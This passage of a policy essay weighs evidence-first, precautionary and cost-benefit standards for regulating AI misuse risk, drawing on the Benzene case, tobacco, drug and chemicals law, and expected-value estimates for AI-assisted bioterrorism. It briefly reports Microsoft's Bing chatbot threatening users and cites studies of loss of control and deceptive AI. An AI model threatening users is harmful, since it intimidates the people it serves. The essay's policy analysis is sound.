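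The moderate position requires stronger evidence for measures that are more burdensome or harder to undo. Few people would reject that in principle, but they can disagree about which measures count as highly committal. SB 1047 fell somewhere between a ban on downloadable models, which plainly is, and a duty to report accidents, which plainly is not. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the bill would mainly have made developers who spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow a set of safety protocols. He found it hard to see how Newsom could call for safety protocols and veto the bill. In a California State Senate press release, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, rejected any implication that it lacked an empirical basis. Both sides could sincerely say they wanted evidence in proportion to the bill's burden, because they disagreed about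 how heavy that burden was.

### The Benzene decision

U.S. law contains a more precise version of the evidence-first view. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high exposures, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. OSHA had little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million and did not think it needed any. Its policy was to presume that no amount of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless someone clearly proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve. By OSHA's figures, employers would invest about $266 million and spend roughly another $200 million in the first year, and about 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

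In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on benzene exposure. Stevens (1980), writing for a plurality, held that OSHA could not make industry prove that benzene was safe. The agency had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit "more likely than not" presented a significant risk of material harm to health.

Stevens gave two examples to illustrate the word "significant". If a drink of chlorinated water has a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly is not significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapor that contains 2 percent benzene has a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it. Stevens left it to the agency to decide initially where a risk becomes significant within this millionfold range.

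"More likely than not" describes how sure the agency must be that the risk is significant, not how likely the harm must be. A regulator who applied the same test to AI would have to show that the model probably adds a significant risk, which it could do even if an attack were unlikely. If an attack could kill thousands of people, an added chance of one in a thousand per year might well qualify.

OSHA had argued that such a burden would force it to wait for workers to die. Stevens disagreed, because the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could use the best available evidence and make assumptions that risked protecting workers too much rather than too little, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. It could also require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the legal limit, then lower the limit if the results showed it was too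 high.

Judging by the numbers in the case, OSHA might have met this burden if it had tried. According to industry testimony, existing exposures caused at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that rate comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half of Stevens's one in a thousand and far above one in a billion. OSHA rejected the estimate as too low but never found that the risk was significant, and Stevens declined to say what the evidence could have supported. In 1987 OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million, this time with estimates of the risk. Workers had waited seven years for a finding that the agency could perhaps have made at the start. At oral argument Stevens had told the industry's counsel, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result", according to *The Benzene Case*, a law review note.

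*Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, the Benzene case, is a narrower precedent than its reputation suggests. Only three justices, including Stevens, signed the passage on the burden of proof. A fourth, Lewis Powell, agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk before tightening an existing limit. Four dissented, and Marshall accused the plurality of ignoring the plain meaning of the statute. OSHA nevertheless tried to make all its later rules conform to the plurality's language, according to a casebook on H2O, an open legal publishing platform. In its 1981 cotton dust decision, the U.S. Supreme Court settled a question the Benzene case had left open, holding that OSHA did not also have to show that a rule's benefits justified its costs. The agency must prove a significant risk, but once it has, it may regulate strictly.

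Stevens based the burden of proof on the wording of one statute and on the ordinary rule that whoever proposes a regulation must prove the need for it. He noted that Congress had instead required industry to prove safety for some other toxic substances. The case therefore shows how an evidence-first rule can work, but it gives legislators no reason to choose that rule for AI.

The evidence also differs. Researchers had counted leukemia deaths among workers exposed to high levels of benzene and could extrapolate to lower levels. Nobody has a similar count of biological attacks by people using AI. A regulator would have to extrapolate from harmless laboratory tasks and written questions, so its case would depend almost entirely on how freely it could use the cautious assumptions that Stevens allowed.

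### Biased evidence and the tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that the evidence a government has is a skewed sample of the evidence it could have. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, for instance, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Lawyers advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. A record without accidents can mislead too. By their account, nine successful launches of the space shuttle Challenger contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the launch that destroyed it.

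Research on misuse shows some of these biases. Companies hold the records of what their users ask for, and Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. The largest laboratory trial studied novices, who are much easier to recruit than trained biologists. But bias can also exaggerate a danger. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies relevant to whether AI systems could escape human control. They suspect their sample over-represents striking positive findings, because null results attract less attention. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise argue that many studies of deceptive or scheming AI need stronger evidence before anyone bases deployment or regulatory decisions on them. Bias in the evidence therefore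 does not by itself show that the true risk is higher than it looks.

A more serious difficulty for the evidence-first view is that some evidence cannot be obtained in advance. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to run realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities. They conclude that applying the same evidence threshold to every risk is not neutral, since it favors action on risks that are easy to study. They were writing about loss of control, but the point applies at least as well to biological weapons, where a realistic test would be a crime. If regulators had to produce direct evidence that AI helps people build such weapons, they could do so only after someone had used AI to build one. Defenders of the evidence-first view can avoid this result by accepting indirect evidence, as Stevens did, but they then have to say which indirect evidence would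 satisfy them.

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have long used calls for more proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor testified that Congress should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print these remarks beside a passage from the 2024 congressional letter against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess the source of each.

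Similar wording proves little, since people can ask for evidence honestly or as a delaying tactic. The tobacco case also differs from AI misuse because the industry was contesting evidence about deaths that had already happened, while opponents of AI restrictions mostly point to an absence of such evidence. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the U.S. Surgeon General had announced in 1964 that smoking causes it.

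The early science of climate change and the ozone layer is a closer parallel. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe researchers predicting damage before anyone had detected it and then looking for it because of the prediction. Waiting to detect harm would have been a mistake in those cases. However, those predictions rested on well-tested physics and chemistry, while predictions about AI misuse rely much more on judgement. The panel that forecast the Active Site result, for example, greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed. The alarm also turned out to be justified in all the historical cases and excessive in Kapoor and Narayanan's encryption example, so neither selection shows how often early warnings are right.

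The tobacco comparison does support the narrower claim that a company holding the relevant evidence should not be able to win because nobody else has it. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company, wrote that demanding scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". It is much easier to show that a significant risk probably exists, as the Benzene case required, but only if the people who must show it can see the evidence.

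### Rules that produce evidence

Governments face an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. Bengio and colleagues say it arises because AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. The strength of the evidence varies by risk. They find robust evidence of harms from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the evidence for some other risks, particularly those that depend on future abilities, comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. They recommend no policies, and their writing group included Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper, so people who disagree about what to do share this description of the problem.

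To reduce the dilemma, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits *what* developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits *how* they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance about a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the less a government knows, the more it gains by making companies report what they know.

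Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. For example, developers would register their most advanced models, assess the risks themselves and have outsiders do so too, report serious incidents, and document their security and shutdown procedures. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare one company's documents with another's. In February 2025, before several jurisdictions passed new disclosure laws, they credited the European Union with fully adopting nine of the 15 and the United States with one.

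The proposal also weakens the objection that a hasty rule may have the wrong target. Casper and colleagues admit that a model's cost and the computing power used to train it are poor guides to its danger. A government that uses these measures to decide which models to ban may ban harmless ones, but if it uses them only to decide which models companies must register, the result of a mistake is unnecessary paperwork. Much of SB 1047 consisted of process rules, so on this reasoning it needed less prior evidence than Newsom asked for. But the bill would also have required companies to be able to shut down models under their control, whereas Casper and colleagues propose only that companies document whether they have a procedure for doing so.

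Process rules can differ greatly in how much they burden companies, however. Publishing existing test results costs a company little, but a laboratory trial of uplift on the scale of Active Site's is so slow and expensive that requiring one before each release would work much like a ban. The evidence-first view's own criteria, how burdensome a measure is and how hard it would be to reverse, are therefore a better guide than the rule's legal form.

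The two sides largely agree on the less burdensome measures. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground between people who do and do not consider AI a normal technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* they also support incident reporting and whistleblower protections, which they expect to help whatever happens with AI. According to Casper and colleagues, the 2024 article by Bommasani's group called for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what regulators should do about them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, recommends that policymakers set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for the leading developers. Stevens would have allowed something similar for benzene,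 with employers testing workers at exposures that OSHA had not yet shown to be dangerous.

All of them would place at least part of the burden of production on developers, but they have not agreed on who should bear the burden of persuasion if the evidence is still inconclusive after developers have produced it. It sometimes will be, because developers cannot disclose results from tests that nobody may lawfully run, and long trials produce results only after the models have changed. Under the evidence-first view, the release then goes ahead. A government can tolerate that more easily if the company reports incidents and can still withdraw the model than if it has published the model's files for anyone to download.

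## The precautionary view that developers must show their systems are safe

People who hold the precautionary view think a model should not be released until its developer has shown that it is safe. They borrow the idea from environmental policy, where German lawmakers began restricting suspected pollutants in the 1970s without waiting for conclusive evidence of harm. But most statements of the precautionary principle do not demand proof of safety, and several of the best arguments for the principle support a weaker requirement.

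### Three versions of the principle

The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) contains the mildest well-known version of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much, and the declaration does not assign the burden of proof.

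In a stronger version, uncertainty is itself a reason to act. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, describes this version as the rule that we must take serious measures to prevent any serious harm we cannot rule out. Under this rule, people who want a restriction need much less evidence, but they still have to point to a credible threat.

Only the strongest version of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) reproduces a statement that 32 scientists, scholars, treaty negotiators and activists agreed on at a meeting in Wisconsin in January 1998. They called for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even before scientists have fully established cause and effect. They also wrote that whoever proposes an activity must bear the burden of proof, so that the public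 does not have to prove it harmful.

Suppose a regulator has one inconclusive laboratory trial and several alarming forecasts about a new AI model. Under the Rio version, the regulator may not reject a cheap safeguard just because the trial was inconclusive. Under a version that treats uncertainty as a reason to act, the regulator should require the safeguard. Under the Wingspread version, the company may not release the model until it shows that the model is safe.

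All three versions have a harm condition (how bad the threat must be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence must be) and a remedy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a general form from the economist Alan Randall: if there is evidence stronger than *E* of a threat more serious than *T*, we should use a remedy more potent than *R*. People who agree that AI calls for precaution may still disagree about *E*, *T* or *R*. For example, someone might accept test scores on virology questions as enough evidence for filtering dangerous requests, but not for banning the model.

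### Preparing for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends precaution with a decision rule called maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, the rule would be absurdly cautious. If one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore borrows conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and applies maximin only where all four hold, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out:

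- nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have unacceptable possible outcomes;
- those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner gives the everyday example of buying insurance, where we give up a little money we would hardly miss to avoid a loss we could not bear.

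Biological misuse of AI plausibly meets three of the conditions. Estimates of its likelihood are unreliable, a large epidemic would be unacceptable, and experiments have shown that AI helps novices with some of the written work involved. Whether it meets the remaining condition depends on the precaution. If a company refuses to give detailed help with building dangerous viruses, almost all its customers lose nothing they care about. If it withholds the whole model, people lose a tool for medicine, science and ordinary work, which many of them value highly. Gardiner's argument therefore supports narrow safeguards much better than it supports keeping models off the market.

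It also matters whether the precaution guarantees that we avoid catastrophe. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel reads Gardiner as requiring this guarantee. One company cannot provide it by withholding its model while its rivals sell similar ones.

### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) take a more radical position in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, demanding "scientific near-certainty" of safety from whoever proposes a dangerous activity. They restrict this demand to risks of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. They accept ordinary weighing of costs and benefits for harm that stays local.

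Their argument begins with repetition. If each exposure to a risk has a probability *p* of causing ruin, the probability of ruin after *n* independent exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the probability of ruin per exposure, is one in 10,000, a single exposure looks reasonable. But the probability of ruin is 63 percent after 10,000 exposures and over 99 percent after 50,000. A society that accepts each small risk because it is small will therefore eventually be ruined. Taleb and his co-authors argue that ruin is an infinite harm because it destroys the whole future. Any nonzero probability of infinite harm outweighs every finite benefit. We also can't wait for evidence of harm, because the first clear evidence would be the ruin itself.

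Restricting the precautionary view to ruin leaves out most AI misuse. An attack on a hospital's computers could kill patients, but it would not end civilisation. Taleb and colleagues include pandemics among the events whose effects can cascade across a connected world, so an engineered pandemic is the most likely kind of misuse to qualify. Even so, humanity has recovered from every past pandemic, and only a far worse one would count as ruin.

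The repetition argument is sound if the risk stays the same each time. If the risk starts at one in 10,000 and halves with every exposure, the total never reaches one in 5,000. Successive AI releases are also not independent exposures, since a model that closely resembles its rivals adds little to the danger they already pose. But the argument shows a weakness in judging releases one at a time. If 200 releases each added an independent one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, every company could call its own risk small even though the combined chance would be about 18 percent.

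The appeal to infinite cost is harder to defend. Withholding AI also carries some chance of ruin, for example if an unreleased model would have helped stop a deadly natural pandemic. With an infinite cost on both sides, the calculation favours neither. Taleb and his co-authors could answer that humanity has survived natural dangers for a very long time, and they treat some natural risks as "practically of probability zero". That answer is reasonable, but it means ignoring a probability that is not exactly zero, which they do not allow for new technology. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) shows how general the difficulty is by proving impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle. The results illustrate how hard it is to reconcile these versions with *any* trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

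### The maker knows the product best

Another argument for reversing the burden, which applies even without a risk of catastrophe, is that a manufacturer usually knows more about its product than anyone else, can test it first, and earns the profits. SEHN complains that existing policies give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove what harmed them, which is difficult.

The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a product's safety. According to the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a company has an incentive to study its product if it must show that the product is safe, but may deliberately avoid studying it if the product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise.

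This applies strongly to AI. Before a release, only the developer can run the model without its safeguards or decide which outsiders may do so. The developer can also afford the tests. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than 2 percent of that. But intelligence agencies know more than developers about which groups want biological weapons, and independent laboratories have less reason than developers to design a test that a model will pass.

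Developers' access to evidence is a good reason to give them the burden of production. It also justifies deciding against a developer that withholds results or declines to run a feasible test, because developers would otherwise benefit from the lack of evidence. But if a developer has run every feasible test and published everything, and the results are inconclusive, it knows no more than the regulator about the open question, so deciding who loses requires some other argument. Arcuri favours sharing the burden, with opponents of an activity providing some evidence that it might cause serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents providing the information needed for approval.

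### What drug and chemicals law require

Medicines are the most familiar case of placing the burden of proof on the developer. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The company had not tested it for safety, and no law required it to. The next year Congress ordered companies to submit safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but a company could begin selling after 60 days if the FDA raised no objection. Congress changed that rule only in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Since then a company has had to obtain the FDA's approval and provide substantial evidence that the drug works.

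To get a drug approved, a company has to show the FDA, by adequate tests, that the drug is safe for the use described on its label. The FDA judges safety against the benefit to the patients concerned, so it approves chemotherapy drugs that make many patients very ill. For serious diseases, it can accept early signs of benefit, such as shrinking tumours, and require the company to confirm the benefit after approval.

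The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, has an article headed "No data, no market", but most companies still do not have to persuade anyone that their chemicals are safe. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its properties and uses. The required data increase with the quantity, and from ten tonnes a year the company must also carry out a safety assessment. The European Chemicals Agency checks whether the registration is complete, and a company registering a new substance can normally start production if it hears no objection within three weeks.

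European lawmakers explicitly based REACH on the precautionary principle, but it puts the burden of persuasion on companies for only a small minority of chemicals. These are listed as especially hazardous, and some cause cancer. A company that wants to keep using one must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. When the authorities want to restrict other substances, they must show that the risk is unacceptable.

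A similar law for AI could require test results for every advanced model and proof of adequate safety only for models with particularly dangerous abilities. The comparison with drugs is limited, however, because drug trials mostly measure what happens when patients take a drug as directed, while a study of AI misuse has to estimate what people will do when they deliberately defeat a model's safeguards. A drug's active ingredient also stays the same through years of trials, whereas an AI company may replace its model before the first trial ends.

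### Why ask AI developers for proof of safety?

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* both keep the burden of persuasion on developers of the most dangerous models. Zhang and colleagues come close to this position but would accept much stronger safeguards in place of proof.

Advocates of this position argue that some harms are irreversible. A government can tighten the rules after a faulty product injures a few customers, but it cannot responsibly wait for a first engineered epidemic before acting. They also argue that the developer has the best access to evidence, and so is best placed to find out beforehand whether its model would help cause such an epidemic. Many ask for a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer explains why its evidence is sufficient instead of only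 reporting a test score.

The people an attack would kill are also mostly strangers who never agreed to the risk. Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we do not know, we should presume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She illustrates caution with a choice between law school, which offers a 99 percent chance of a career worth 1, and music school, which offers a 10 percent chance of a career worth 10. If failure is worth nothing, law averages 0.99 and music averages 1, so music is slightly better on average. A cautious person might square the probability of success before multiplying, which gives about 0.98 for law and 0.1 for music. Better outcomes still count for that person, but they have to be much better to make up for a lower chance of success.

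Buchak was writing about future generations and the climate, but the same presumption would justify asking an AI company for more than an even balance of evidence. AI's possible benefits to those same strangers, who include patients waiting for new treatments, would still have to be weighed. Buchak offers her theory as an alternative to the strong precautionary principle because her theory takes the downsides of precautions into account.

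### Precautions carry risks too

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Under that version, the mere possibility of harm to people or nature is enough to require regulation, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Regulation also creates possible risks, so anyone who applied the rule consistently would have to forbid both acting and not acting. Sunstein accepts the weak version, which no reasonable person would reject.

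His figures for arsenic in American drinking water show that a regulator who looks only at worst cases can find one both in keeping a limit and in tightening it. In the worst case, more than 100 people a year might die under the existing limit of 50 parts per billion. Lowering it to 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But the spending also harms health, because it makes people poorer. Some researchers estimate that one person dies for every $7 million that regulation costs, and others put the figure at $50 million. The stricter limit might therefore cause about 30 deaths a year on the first estimate, or about four on the second.

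AI safeguards can do harm in the same way. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses may also block a vaccine researcher, and delaying a model's release may keep programmers from using it to fix security flaws. Sunstein similarly argues that long testing of medicines before approval protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones.

Defenders reply that most versions of the principle apply only to severe threats and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Gardiner's conditions avoid the paralysis by limiting maximin to cases where people give up little they care about. Steel thinks this makes the principle nearly trivial, since other decision rules would recommend the same precaution in such easy cases. He also thinks that ignoring threats below a fixed level of evidence isn't enough to avoid the paralysis, because a precaution's side effects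 may pass that level too.

Steel's own answer is to require proportionality, which combines consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. To find a suitable version, a regulator first sets a safety target, then looks for the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives consistent advice. Steel also insists that uncertainty must never justify inaction against a serious threat, so the regulator cannot keep delaying action by asking for more studies.

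Suppose a regulator wants to prevent mass deaths from an engineered epidemic. A rule banning any activity that could possibly cause mass deaths would contradict itself, because banning advanced AI could possibly cause them too, by slowing work on vaccines. The regulator can instead require more evidence, and block a plausible route to mass deaths only if experiments support important steps along it. Experiments with novices give some support of this kind for AI-assisted biology. Nobody has comparable evidence that filtering detailed questions about dangerous viruses would cause mass deaths, so the rule can support a filter without contradicting itself. Opponents of a blanket ban might well find such evidence against the ban, and the same rule would then rule out the ban. Even if they don't, a filter that is enough to meet the regulator's target would be more efficient than withholding the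 model.

This seems to be the best reply to Sunstein, though it relies heavily on judgements about what counts as a catastrophe. Reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Neil Manson notes that Steel calls the effects of climate change catastrophic because many millions could suffer. Steel denies that a carbon tax would be an economic catastrophe, although it might reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050. Manson sees no clear basis for comparing the two. A regulator would have the same trouble comparing a small chance of an epidemic with years of slower medical research.

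Manson also warns against counting the same harm more than once. If scientists, regulators and the decision rule are each cautious, the combined bias towards safety may be greater than anyone intended. This could easily happen in AI testing. Researchers might choose a lenient cut-off so as not to miss a harmful effect, and the regulator might then require unusually strong proof that the reported effect is not real. Each choice is defensible alone, but whoever sets the standard of proof should know how much caution is already built into the test.

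### Proving a negative

Sunstein also objects that the strong version imposes a burden of proof that "cannot be met". No developer can show that nobody will ever misuse its model, and a record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. Taleb and colleagues compare relying on such a record to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player survived. Even if 100 comparable releases had caused no catastrophe, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the risk per release would be about 3 percent. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe.

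The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that reversing the burden of proof means demanding absolute certainty. Proponents have to prove safety to some threshold, just as opponents would otherwise have to prove harm. A developer can often prove a limited negative, such as Active Site's finding against a fivefold increase in novices' success. A rule could specify the people, the tasks and the largest tolerable effect in advance, much as drug law ties safety to the labeled use.

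Even a limited claim may take too long to prove. If a regulator required developers to rule out a doubling of novices' success before every release, each model would need a trial several times larger than Active Site's, and the rule would amount to a ban. A workable rule would let the developer rely on trials of earlier models, or release the model to vetted users while a new trial runs. The FDA's use of early evidence for serious diseases is a precedent for adjusting the standard when delay is harmful. The precedent is imperfect because a drug stops harming new patients once it is withdrawn, but a pathogen can keep spreading.

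### When trials find no effect

A null result doesn't undermine the Rio version, because its supporters claim only that uncertainty is no excuse for postponing a cost-effective measure, not that AI has increased misuse. Active Site's result leaves this kind of uncertainty, since it is compatible with AI more than doubling novices' success.

The version that treats uncertainty as a reason to act also remains defensible, provided that something other than the null result makes the threat credible. Hopster, a philosopher who has examined this requirement, observes that we should not take precautions against any "dreamed-up catastrophe". The evidence for biological misuse is the large gains on written tasks and the finding that wrong advice, which newer models give less often, caused some of the laboratory failures. If those findings had also been null, the case for special precautions would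 be much weaker. The threat must also be credible for the particular model and misuse, so evidence about biology cannot justify restrictions aimed at cyberattacks.

When evidence is incomplete in this way, toxicologists usually take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 to set one for humans, until better data justify a different figure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such margins as assumptions that people can act on without believing them. An AI regulator could similarly plan for the top of Active Site's range, a success rate 2.62 times as high with AI as without it, add a margin for newer models, and lower the figure if larger trials found a smaller effect.

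The Wingspread version is defensible only if it states a limit on the risk and sets a standard of proof that a feasible trial could meet. If developers must prove safety with near-certainty, trials cannot affect the decision, because a null result would not be enough to permit release and a positive result would only block a model that was already blocked. Active Site's trial would have satisfied a limit of three times novices' unaided success, but not a limit of twice that success. If large enough trials on current models later ruled out a doubling as well, developers would have met their burden of proof, and a regulator who still refused release would need a reason other than a lack of proof.

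## The cost-benefit view that the costs of error set the standard

On the cost-benefit view, a regulator compares how bad each kind of mistake would be, without presuming that a model is safe or dangerous. A cheap safeguard against a terrible harm then needs little evidence, while an expensive restriction on a useful model needs a lot. Kaplow notes that doctors similarly reserve costly and dangerous cancer treatments for patients who are almost certain to benefit, but may recommend a vitamin with no serious side effects on a small chance that it helps.

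### The rule and the standard of proof

Suppose a harm has a probability *p* of happening in a given year and would cause a loss *L*. A safeguard costs *C* a year and averts a share *r* of the harm. Without the safeguard, the expected loss (the loss weighted by its probability) is *p* × *L*. With the safeguard, society pays *C* and still faces an expected loss of (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*. Paying for the safeguard is worthwhile if

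*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

A measure can be justified even if the harm is unlikely. If a filter costs $10 million a year and would avert half of a $10 billion loss, it pays for itself once *p* exceeds 0.2 percent. But *C* includes everything people give up because of the measure, such as the work scientists lose when a model wrongly refuses their questions. METR suggests that developers who introduce safeguards early can reduce such refusals by learning from customers.

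Often the main doubt is whether a danger exists at all, so it helps to restate the rule as a standard of proof. Let *q* be the probability that the danger is real. Acting carries an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *C*(false alarm), and not acting carries an expected cost of *q* × *C*(missed harm). Acting is better if

*q* > *C*(false alarm) / [*C*(false alarm) + *C*(missed harm)]

If a missed harm and a false alarm are equally bad, the standard of proof is 50 percent, or "more likely than not". If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the standard falls to 10 percent. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed harm, it rises to 75 percent.

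The two formulas are the same rule. If the danger is real, society can expect to lose *L*, and the safeguard would avert *r* × *L* of that loss. A false alarm wastes *C*, while a missed harm costs society *r* × *L* minus the *C* saved by not acting. With these values, the standard of proof becomes *C* / (*r* × *L*).

On the cost-benefit view, the costs of error set the standard of proof, so neither side has a standing burden. If a 10 percent chance of danger justifies a restriction, a developer can avoid the restriction by showing that the chance of safety is above 90 percent. Unless the estimated chance of danger is exactly 10 percent, the outcome is the same whichever side has to persuade the regulator.

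Someone who gave even odds to a doubling of novices' success before the Active Site trial would give it a 28 percent chance after the null result, which is well below a "more likely than not" standard. But if ignoring a real doubling would be three times as bad as responding to an imaginary one, the standard is 25 percent, and a regulator should act despite the null result.

Kaplow derives the standard for licensing decisions by imagining that an official becomes slightly stricter. The official will then block a few more harmful activities and a few more harmless ones, and should keep tightening until the harm avoided no longer exceeds the benefits lost. The right standard therefore depends on the mix of applications. If 70 in 100 are harmful, weaker evidence justifies a refusal than if only 30 are. The prospect of refusal also affects earlier decisions, such as whether a drug company starts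 a research project. A strict standard for releasing AI models could similarly discourage developers from training both dangerous models and useful ones that might look dangerous.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have made a similar argument about when to accept a hypothesis. In a 1953 passage that Wavell quotes, Richard Rudner argued that we should demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, because a mistake about the drug would be much worse. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". He held that values cannot make a hypothesis more probable, but that we need them to decide how probable it must be before we accept it.

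Other philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, thought scientists should leave the consequences of error to the people who use their results. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, replies that scientists make many of the relevant choices inside a study, where no policymaker sees them. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of liver tumours in rats given dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The paper industry requested the 1990 review, in which a panel of seven experts settled disagreements by majority vote. The new count led Maine to relax its regulations. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless risks endangering the public, while one who calls them all cancerous risks imposing needless costs on industry.

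Researchers who study AI misuse face similar choices when they decide whether an attack plan is viable or whether a sample counts as a success. Blind scoring, which Active Site used, keeps graders from favouring one group. Douglas accepts that it can reduce the problem if borderline cases are spread evenly between the groups. Researchers can also publish the size of an effect and its margin of error, so that a regulator can apply a different standard. This achieves much of the division of labour that Jeffrey and McMullin wanted, but someone still has to decide what counts as a success.

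### A worked example

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters and experts to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3 percent. It rose to 0.7 percent when respondents were asked to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent succeeded without it.

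The added risk is 0.4 percentage points a year. If an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, the added expected loss is $4 billion a year, and a safeguard that averts a quarter of it is worth

0.004 × 0.25 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

Nobody knows whether AI will provide such uplift. If the chance is 10 percent, the safeguard is worth $100 million a year, so a filter that costs $50 million a year would be worth buying, even though there is a 90 percent chance that it guards against nothing. Even if the uplift is real, it would cause only one extra outbreak every 250 years on average.

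Other reasonable inputs give very different answers. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Their median forecast of the risk rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A quarter of the respondents put the initial risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more.

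*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the harm from AI that helps attackers plan and enables another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The estimated annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths, or roughly $100 billion in losses, each year. The increase in probability is only about twice that in the example above, but the loss is 25 times as large, mainly because the epidemics are much deadlier.

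| Inputs | Yearly value of the safeguard if the uplift is certain | Yearly value at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Half of novices succeed with AI (risk rises to 1.3%) | $2.5 billion | $250 million |
| Survey of 46 experts (0.3% to 1.5%) | $3 billion | $300 million |
| Initial risk of 0.005%, rising in the same proportion | $17 million | $1.7 million |
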